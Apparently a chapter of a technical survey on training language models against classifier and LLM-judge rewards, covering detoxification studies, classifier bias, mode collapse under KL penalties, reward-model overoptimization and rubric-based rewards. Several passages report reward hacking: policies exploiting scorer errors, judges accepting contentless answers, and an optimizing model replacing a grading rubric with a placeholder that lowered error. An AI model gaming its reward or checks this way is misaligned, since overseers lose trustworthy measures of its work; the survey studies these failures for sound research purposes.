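Lu and colleagues had people compare pairs of continuations, one by Quark and one by another model. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, raters judged Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, with no winner in the other 72%. On a separate set of creative-writing prompts, Quark's text was judged less toxic in 18% of pairs and more toxic in 6%. Raters also picked Quark's text as more fluent slightly more often than GPT-2's.

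People noticed a modest improvement. Most of GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts were never toxic, so most pairs left little to improve. But a frozen classifier can produce changes that people notice when most texts have room to change. When the researchers trained GPT-2 away from negative text with a sentiment classifier as the reward, raters found its text more positive in 58% of pairs and the original model's text more positive in only 4%.

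The human comparison also supports Quark's advantage over other methods less than Lu and colleagues claim. They write that raters found its text less toxic than every alternative's. On RealToxicityPrompts, however, raters comparing Quark with PPO chose each in 12% of pairs. The result was the same against DAPT, which just continues training GPT-2 on non-toxic text. DAPT's toxicity probability was 0.360, ten times Quark's. Lu and colleagues reported no error bars, so the ratings may have missed a small difference, but the tenfold difference in the automatic metric did not show up in them.

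Li and colleagues asked five students to rate texts from 0 to 10 for being polite, respectful and reasonable. TOLE scored 8.2, Quark 7.9, and GeDi, which steers generation with a second language model, 7.5. The API ranked the three methods in the same order, but the students rated no text from the untreated GPT-2, so we can't tell from their ratings how much any of the methods helped. Wu and colleagues used human raters for a question-answering task but not for toxicity, and Faal and colleagues used no human raters.

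Welbl and colleagues did much more extensive human testing. They tried three ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic, none of which was reinforcement learning. They filtered its training data with the Perspective API, keeping 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents depending on the threshold. They filtered its output by generating up to four continuations and keeping the first that a separate classifier labelled safe. They also used PPLM, which shifts the model's internal activations towards non-toxic text during generation.

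Together, the three methods reduced the toxicity probability to 0.08 on toxic prompts and 0.01 on harmless ones. The researchers' own untreated model had scored 0.87 and 0.44. The best earlier result, from GPT-2 with PPLM, was 0.49 and 0.17, or 6 and 17 times as high.

The researchers then took 300 continuations from each version of the model and had at least three annotators, from a pool of 49, judge whether each one added toxicity to its prompt. Because texts with high toxicity scores had become rare, they included more of them and then reweighted the results. The average human rating fell roughly in step with the average API score, so reducing the automatic score did make the text less toxic to people on average.

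The agreement did not hold for continuations that still scored above 0.75. Annotators found far fewer of them toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with the strength of the intervention. After the strongest interventions, annotators judged most of these high-scoring texts not toxic. The evidence is limited for the model with all three interventions, since it produced only three texts in that range for annotators to rate.

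The share of the API's alarms that are false can rise simply because there is less toxic text to flag. Suppose that among 1,000 texts the API flags 40 toxic ones and 10 harmless ones, so 20% of its alarms are false. If an intervention removes 36 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, 14 flagged texts remain, and 10 of them (71%) are false alarms. Reducing the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

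Much of that harmless text was about particular groups of people. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's flagged texts and 30.2% of the most heavily filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged about a third to be false alarms and a third toxic, with the rest unclear. This estimate is rough, but it fits the classifier's known tendency to overrate the toxicity of text that names such groups.

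### What the models lost

Welbl and colleagues also measured how much the filtering harmed the model, mainly using the loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. The most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters. Its loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic ones. Raters saw almost no difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its output was, so they wouldn't have found this damage by reading samples.

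Filtering harmed the model's predictions unevenly. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterward, it predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. Among the ethnic groups tested, its loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which it had originally predicted better than sentences about European Americans. Filtering also widened an existing gap in loss between tweets in African-American English and tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans.

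The same work also tested whether people, like the API, rate the model's output as more toxic after prompts in African-American English. With tweets as prompts, the filtered model's toxicity probability, measured with the API, was 0.22 after African-American English and 0.14 after the other dialect. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. Their scores before filtering were 0.11 and 0.10, so they found the output less toxic after filtering for both dialects, though the size of the change is uncertain with only 100 texts per condition.

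Welbl and colleagues report that Albert Xu and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), also found that detoxification harms a model's handling of African-American English more than its handling of white-aligned English. Faal and colleagues add that stronger detoxification made the bias worse in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies took place at about the same time. To identify text about minority groups, Xu and colleagues searched for keywords, while Welbl and colleagues used Wikipedia's own categories. The agreement between the studies makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of one method.

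### Does this carry over to reinforcement learning?

Some of the damage probably would not carry over in full to reinforcement learning. Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model was trained on only 22% of the documents, so its training data lacked much of the text that it later failed to predict. Reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on the full data, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near that model. The policy may well still be able to process a dialect or topic that it has learned to avoid in its output.

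But training a policy directly against the API could make the avoidance worse. The data filter acted on documents, not on the model's output, so annotators could still find harmless texts with high scores. A policy trained against the API should learn to write fewer such texts. An evaluation that looks for disagreement among high-scoring texts would then find less of it, because the harmless texts would be missing. Any toxic text that remained would be more likely to have a low score, so researchers who select high-scoring texts for human rating would tend to miss it.

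The KL penalty offers little protection against this kind of loss. Suppose a topic appears in a fraction $m$ of the original model's texts, and the policy drops the topic but otherwise writes as before. The divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\ln(1-m)$$

The divergence penalty restrains large changes to common text much more than the removal of a rare topic. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, 0.7% of the untreated model's texts contained the word "gay". Dropping all of them would produce a divergence of 0.007, which is a penalty of 0.0007 at a coefficient of 0.1. If the classifier's toxicity scores for these texts are only 0.2 higher than for the others, dropping them would raise the average reward by 0.0014, twice the penalty.

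A filter could remove nearly all text about a subject from a model's output and hardly change standard measures of quality. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. For example, a filter might discard texts about female actors 95% of the time and accept everything else. On a 100-token document about a female actor, the loss can then rise by at most 0.03 per token, compared with a normal level of about 3.4.

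The limit applies to filtering, but a similar warning applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also reweights the original model's texts according to their scores. The perplexities in the table are even less informative on this point, because they measure how predictable the policy's own texts are and so leave out any text the policy no longer writes.

It is unclear whether policies such as Quark generate less text about minority groups. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit the API's biases, but they didn't measure this effect. There is reason to expect a reduction, since the reward contains the bias and the penalty does little to counter it. Still, a topic that comes up in fewer than one text in a hundred may get few updates.

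### A reward with fewer false alarms

Faal and colleagues designed Reinforce-Detoxify in response to these findings. They reasoned that if the classifier's bias causes the side effect, a less biased classifier should reduce toxicity without it. They trained theirs on six tasks at once, using about 1.8 million labeled comments from Jigsaw. One task is to detect toxicity, and another is to identify its type, such as a threat or an insult. The other four are to recognize whether a comment mentions a gender, religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation. All six tasks share one underlying network, a version of BERT. They hoped that training the network to recognize mentions of a group separately from toxicity would make it less likely to confuse the two.

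The new classifier caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a version trained only to detect toxicity, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%. These figures cover all comments together, so they don't show whether the design reduced false alarms about identity groups, as it was meant to. For the toxicity task, the researchers also left out the disputed comments, which some annotators, but fewer than half, had called toxic. These made up about a fifth of all comments.

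Another test used the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders, ethnicities and religions as prompts. GPT-2's toxicity probability was 0.52 for prompts about women and 0.43 for prompts about men. After training, both were about 0.02. The probability fell from 0.45 to 0.018 for prompts about African Americans and from 0.37 to 0.018 for prompts about European Americans. Perplexity stayed about the same or improved for most groups but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion. GPT-2 continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with sex, drug use and violence, while the trained policy wrote about a film and its studio.

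These results are encouraging, but they don't resolve the objection that Welbl and colleagues raised. The policy's continuations of prompts about these groups are less toxic according to the API, which has its own biases about such text, but the policy may now write about the groups less readily than before. A policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a religion would also score well, and the rise in perplexity for religious prompts is compatible with this kind of behavior.

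The experiment also can't show that the debiased reward made the difference, because Faal and colleagues compared their policy with the original GPT-2 and three other detoxification methods, but not with a policy trained on the ordinary version of their classifier. If they trained that second policy, they could count how often each policy still mentions the groups unprompted, measure how well each predicts text by and about those groups, and ask people to rate the output of both.

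## Why does text degenerate when a classifier's score is pushed too far?

The policies in the toxicity experiments still wrote fluent and varied text at the end of training. Researchers at OpenAI, however, accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a scorer for positive sentiment, and it ended up writing about wedding parties whatever story it had to continue. The change of scene usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

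Janus (2022) heard this account from Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on this kind of training, and retells it in *Mysteries of mode collapse* as "something like this". Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so the run happened before then. Janus gives no samples, scores or penalty coefficient. The researchers had tried only openings from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated further.

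The closest first-hand account is the sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, who expected that training on the classifier's score without a KL penalty would produce incoherent text. The wedding stories were coherent, so that run probably had some penalty, or somebody stopped it before the text became incoherent.

The stories probably ended in weddings because the scorer was a weak predictor of sentiment that gave weddings a higher, more confident score than other happy events. It also rated how positive the text was, not how well it followed from the opening, so the same ending scored best for every story. A scorer that rates how well a text answers a question would give its highest scores to different texts for different questions.

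### A wrong scorer or a single best text

Text can degenerate in this way for two reasons. The scorer may give its highest ratings to texts that people would not want. Even if the scorer rates every individual text correctly, the policy may repeat itself because the training objective has a single best text and does not reward variety.

A 2020 OpenAI summarization project clearly shows how a scorer can be wrong. Janus discusses samples from a policy trained too much against the project's reward model. The summaries follow one template and contain misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise", which the labelers behind the reward model are very unlikely to have liked. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, has a cruder sample, which is just the word "Javascript" repeated over and over.

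A policy can go wrong even when the scorer makes no mistakes. For example, a user might ask for a random number between 0 and 100. Any number in the range is a good answer, so a scorer that reads one answer at a time should give them all the same score. A policy that always answers 97 then earns as much as one that picks evenly. The user wanted an even spread, but the scorer can't detect one from a single answer.

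Janus found that when text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, was asked for a random number, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. Janus first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned that OpenAI had apparently trained the model by another method. Narrow output is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused it.

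The two faults call for different checks. Readers can tell that a high-scoring text is bad by reading it alone, but they have to compare many outputs to notice that all of them are alike. The wedding stories probably had both faults. An abrupt jump to a wedding is a poor way to continue a story, and a model that writes only wedding scenes is of little use.

### Why reward alone leaves one text

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the objective by itself is enough to cause collapse. Take one prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes text $y$ and $r(y)$ the score of that text. Without a KL penalty, training maximizes the average score:

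$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

Let $y^*$ be the text with the highest score. Moving a small amount of probability $\epsilon$ from any other text $y$ to $y^*$ changes the average by

$$\epsilon\,\big[r(y^*) - r(y)\big] > 0$$

The average can therefore keep rising until all the probability is on $y^*$, however small its lead. If one text scores 0.991 and a thousand others score 0.990, the optimal policy never produces the other thousand. If several texts tie for first place, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same reward, including putting it all on one.

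Korbak and colleagues stress that the optimal policy collapses onto the highest-scoring text even if training covers every possible text and the scores match human preferences exactly. Real runs stop before they reach this optimum and can reinforce only text that the policy has produced, so a policy may well collapse onto the best text it found instead of the best one possible.

People sometimes want a model to collapse onto one answer, as when they ask for the capital of France. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user may want only the best translation or summary, but they reply that a full distribution over answers also gives a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. The case for variety is simpler in stories and conversation, where variety is part of the quality that the score should measure.

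### What the KL penalty changes

With the KL penalty written out text by text, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

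The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

Putting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Under $\pi^*$, every text the starting model could have written keeps some probability, and the score determines how much.

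Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the score as the evidence. Suppose a classifier gives each text a probability $p$ of being inoffensive, the reward is $\ln p$, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $\pi^*$ is the distribution a developer would get by sampling from the starting model and keeping each text with probability $p$. This kind of preference doesn't cause collapse, because texts with equal scores keep their original proportions.

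A small example shows how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations. Text A has a starting probability of 0.90 and a reward of 0, text B has 0.09 and a reward of 1, and text C has 0.01 and a reward of 3.

| Policy | Text A | Text B | Text C | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Best policy at $\beta = 1$ | 66.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
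| Best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ | 16.1% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| Best policy at $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 2.99 | 4.57 |
| Best policy with no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 4.61 |

At $\beta = 1$, the weights before division by $Z$ are 0.90, $0.09\,e \approx 0.245$ and $0.01\,e^3 \approx 0.201$. They add up to 1.346, so text C gets a probability of 0.201/1.346, or about 15%. At $\beta = 0.25$, the reward multiplies C's starting weight by $e^{12}$, about 163,000, and C's probability rises to about 99.6%. A penalty therefore prevents complete collapse, but with a weak one the model produces C so often that a user could not tell the difference.

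Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The best policy also depends heavily on whether the reward is a classifier's probability or its log-odds. Suppose the starting model writes two texts equally often, the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of being positive, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then writes the higher-scoring text about 1.09 times as often as the other if the reward is the probability, and about ten billion times as often if it is the log-odds.

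More random sampling does not undo the tilt. Developers can raise a model's temperature, a setting that flattens its probabilities by raising them to the power $1/T$. Applied to whole texts from $\pi^*$, this gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\; e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ weakens the effect of the reward, but it also flattens the starting model's distribution, which kept the text fluent. When Janus raised the temperature of text-davinci-002 to 1.4, its stock answers hardly changed. At 1.9, they still followed the old template until they became incoherent. That model was trained differently, but the problem is the same, because temperature cannot weaken what later training added without also weakening what the model had already learned about language.

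### What happens in training

Ziegler and colleagues tested how closely real training follows the formula. They trained the small GPT-2 to write 24 tokens per passage and rewarded it with the log-odds from their Amazon-review classifier. To estimate the best possible reward at each distance from the starting model, they sampled many continuations from that model and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$.

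After two million continuations, the policy's reward was well below the estimated optimum for the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. Reward also kept rising at larger divergences, where estimating the optimum required too many samples to be practical. The estimate takes something like $e^K$ samples at a divergence of $K$, which is about 3,000 at 8, the target in one set of runs, and nearly 500 million at 20.

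A divergence of 8 over 24 tokens means that each token the policy writes is, on a geometric average, about 1.4 times as likely as it was under the starting model. This change is modest for each token but compounds over a passage. Ziegler and colleagues report that higher rewards came with less natural text. But their curve plots the classifier's own score, so it doesn't show the divergence at which readers would have started to prefer the original model.

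In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar task, training GPT-2 to continue film reviews with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Without the KL penalty, the policy scored higher on sentiment, but its text became less natural as measured by perplexity.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted a policy that would write varied questions to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies, so that developers could find its weaknesses. A classifier scored each reply for offensiveness, and a higher score gave the policy a higher reward. Questions from an untrained model drew an offensive reply about 4% of the time. After training with a weak KL penalty, the figure was above 40%, but the questions had lost their variety, and most asked some version of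 what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

The classifier was probably right about most of those replies, so the repetition seems to come more from the objective than from scoring errors. One effective question was enough to earn the reward repeatedly. The thousandth version of that question adds almost nothing for a developer, but a scorer that evaluates one exchange at a time cannot account for the repetition.

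Korbak and colleagues list earlier reports of the same loss of fluency or variety beyond sentiment and offensiveness, in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and computer code. They conclude that the usual method succeeds because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reward maximization degenerates without a penalty, while other methods that fit a target distribution directly work about as well as reinforcement learning with a penalty. This is a good reason to think about the target before choosing an algorithm, but it does not make the standard method wrong, because both descriptions lead to the same best policy when the penalty is included.

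### How true quality changes as the score rises

A classifier's score can't show when further training starts to do harm. To detect that point, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its labels as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and then scored the policies' texts with both the small and large models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

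With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the true score under reinforcement learning with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far. Because $d$ is a square root, the policy would lose everything it had gained once its divergence reached $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. That is an extrapolation from the formula and not something the researchers observed in every run.

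They also found that a KL penalty raised the small model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true score. In their runs, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

The exact curve is now mostly of historical interest. The language models were small by current standards, and both scorers had learned from preferences, so the fitted numbers can't be carried over to the Perspective API or a film-review classifier. The rise and fall has more support from later work. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

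The square root of the divergence was already a familiar scale. According to Korbak and colleagues, Bai and colleagues had found that the reward grows roughly in proportion to it during training, and Korbak and colleagues had no explanation. A simple case gives the same relation. Suppose the scores of the starting model's texts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the mean score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

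$$\text{gain in score} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of every gain in score is then a real gain in quality, so quality never falls, however far the policy moves. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently at the extremes, for example if strange texts make up a growing share of the highest scores.

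Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how bad this can get. If very large errors are common enough (in statistical terms, if the errors have a heavy tail), a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score at a small divergence without any improvement in quality. Suppose the starting model writes a certain meaningless text once in a billion times, and the policy raises this to once in a hundred. If its other texts stay as they were, the divergence is only

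$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.15$$

If one text in 100 is meaningless and the scorer gives it 1,000, the average rises by about 10, though the other 99 texts are no better than before. If the scorer returns a probability instead, that text can raise the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy-tailed errors in the open reward models they examined, so their result is better read as a limit on what a small divergence can guarantee than as a description of typical runs.

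### What the penalty leaves uncorrected

The formula for the best policy also shows why a KL penalty cannot repair a wrong score. Write the score as true quality $q(y)$ plus an error $e(y)$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; e^{q(y)/\beta}\; e^{e(y)/\beta}$$

The scorer's error multiplies a text's probability just as real quality does. If the scorer overrates one of two equally good and equally common texts by half a point, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ writes that text 148 times as often as the other. Raising $\beta$ to 1 cuts this to 1.6 times, but it weakens the effect of real differences in quality to the same degree.

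The penalty is much better at keeping out gibberish. Suppose a string has 24 random tokens, each with a probability of about 1 in 50,000 under the starting model, while the tokens in ordinary text of the same length have probabilities of about 1 in 10. The random string is less likely by a factor of $5{,}000^{24}$, whose natural logarithm is about 204. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would need about 20 points more reward than the ordinary text to become equally common, and few classifiers produce differences that large.

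A change of theme incurs a much smaller penalty. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's stories ends at a wedding. A policy that always writes such stories, but otherwise keeps to the starting model's style, has a KL divergence of $\ln 10{,}000$, about 9.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.92. Suppose also that weddings raise the classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.99. If the reward is the log-odds, it rises by 4.6, five times the penalty, and the best policy ends practically every story at a wedding. If the reward is the probability itself, it rises by only 0.49, and the best policy writes about weddings in roughly 1.3% of its stories. This invented example shows how a policy under a KL penalty can settle on a fluent, repetitive theme when the scorer overrates it.

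OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder but better-documented case, in which ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses.

OpenAI compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that the reward for the Nerdy style favored the outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI suspects that some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, then went into the training data for later stages and strengthened the habit.

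OpenAI does not say what kind of scorer supplied the reward or how strong any KL penalty was, so the case is not a direct test of the formula. The answers were fluent and a single mention of a goblin could be charming, so no evaluation score dropped and the habit took several model generations to trace. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting model would not have helped much once the starting model had also learned the habit. OpenAI removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered them out of the training data to get rid of the habit.

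## How does a language-model judge turn its verdict on a text into a reward?

A toxicity or sentiment classifier returns a number, but a judge writes text, so developers have to decide how to turn its verdict into a reward. This choice determines which differences between answers the policy can learn from.

### A single grade or an average of grades

The simplest method is to prompt the judge to grade an answer from 1 to 10, read the grade from its reply and rescale it. A grade of 7 then gives a reward of (7 − 1)/9, or about 0.67. But whole-number grades are coarse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges grade pairs of answers on a nine-point scale. GPT-4o gave both answers the same grade in 17% of pairs, and a small Llama model did so in 35%. Coarse grades therefore make it more likely that all the answers in a GRPO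 group get the same reward, in which case the group provides no training signal.

The software that reads the grade also affects the reward. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a judge's grading instructions to bring the judge's grades closer to reference scores. Once, the rewriting model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge replied in prose without grades, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the average score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder. Wahi's system didn't use reinforcement learning, but a training run with the same default would reward answers that the judge had never graded.

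The judge's probabilities contain more information than its most likely grade. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, take the probability $P(i \mid y,x)$ of each grade $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and compute the average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$$

One method averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 6 with a probability of 20%, a 7 with 60% and an 8 with 20%. It gives another answer a 7 with 60% and an 8 with 40%. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.0 and 7.4, so the policy can learn to prefer the second.

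Wang and colleagues found that the average grade identified the better answer more often than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 cases. Among pairs that GPT-4o's single grades left tied, the average was right 72% of the time. When judges wrote out their reasoning before grading, they usually settled on one grade, and the average lost much of its advantage. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning generally helped their judge compare two summaries, so whether to ask for reasoning seems to depend on the task and the form of the verdict.

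### Comparing two answers

A judge can also compare two answers and choose the better one. Lee and colleagues label the answers "1" and "2" and read the judge's probabilities for those two tokens. The order of the answers affects these probabilities, so they run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If the judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the final preference for A is 0.6.

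Some recent judges still favor one position when comparing two texts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while the small Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen's verdicts were also among the most repeatable, so repeatability doesn't show that a judge is right.

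A comparison describes a pair, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. The usual solution is to train a reward model, here called a preference model, on the judge's comparisons instead of people's. If $p$ is the judge's preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$, $R$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, training minimizes

$$-\,p\,\ln \sigma\big(R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big) \;-\; (1-p)\,\ln \sigma\big(R(y_2)-R(y_1)\big)$$

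The training loss is smallest when the network scores the first answer $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the second, where $p$ is the judge's preference for the first answer. A preference of 0.6 trains the network to score the first answer about 0.41 higher. Once trained, the network can score any single answer without the judge.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in an influential early experiment, *Constitutional AI* (2022), to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels of harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, had the model criticize and revise its own answers to provocative prompts, and trained it on the revisions. The model then wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers used these choices and human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the reward.

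Crowdworkers who compared the resulting assistants in conversation found the one trained on the model's verdicts less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels of harm. However, the policy was trained against the preference model rather than the judge, so it could also exploit any errors the preference model made in copying the judge.

### Using the judge's grade directly

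Lee and colleagues' method, direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), removes the preference model. A general-purpose judge doesn't depend on the policy's early texts, so it is less likely than a preference model to become outdated as the policy changes, but it still makes errors.

The policy and the judge were both versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest in a family of Google models. In direct RLAIF, the judge's average grade was the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of the baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning, 74% of the time. A policy trained through a preference model, with a judge of the same size, beat the baseline 68% of the time. When raters compared summaries from the two trained policies side by side, they preferred those from direct RLAIF 60% of the time.

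In a second task, giving helpful replies in a conversation, the trained policy beat its starting model 66% of the time. The judge was an exact copy of that starting model, so a model can improve its answers by training on rewards from its own judgments. This may be because judging an answer is easier for the model than writing a good one.

These results are stronger evidence than most in this area because human evaluators measured the gains. They are also surprising, since PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences in only 62.7% of comparisons when it labeled pairs of summaries. A judge that makes many mistakes can still be useful if the mistakes are mostly unrelated to each other, because training averages over thousands of answers. Fewer errors could do more damage if they all favored the same feature.

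### From rubric items to a reward

One grade for a long answer combines many judgements, such as whether the facts are right and whether anything important is missing. A rubric lists these separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each item. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the reward is

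$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

One of their prompts describes a 65-kilogram patient with a dangerous excess of acid in the blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the patient should get only about 150 at first because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven items. In the experiments, essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9.

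The table below shows scores for two invented answers. One correctly calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Rubric item | Weight | Full dose, calculated | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosage formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
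| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes how severe the condition is | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The answer that recommends five times the safe dose gets the higher reward, because points for showing the work make up for a dangerous conclusion. This result depends on a single doubtful verdict. In the original wording, the item about calculation steps also requires the answer to note the adjusted dose, so a strict judge would mark that item as unmet, and the dangerous answer's reward would fall to 0.38. In a GRPO group of only these two answers, the gap of 0.02 would count as much as a large one.

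Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but developers cannot see how it weighed the items. This version did better overall than the weighted sum in their experiments. It also needs only 16 verdicts for a prompt with 16 answers, while checking an average of 7.5 items separately for each answer takes 120.

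### Checking against a reference answer

When a prompt has a known correct answer, the judge can compare the policy's answer with it and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is a rubric with a single item. Such judges are useful when a simple program would reject a right answer because of its wording or format. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested six such judges on a small model's answers to mathematics problems. Averaged over right and wrong answers, the judges' accuracy was 93% to 99%, but some accepted certain answers that had no content.

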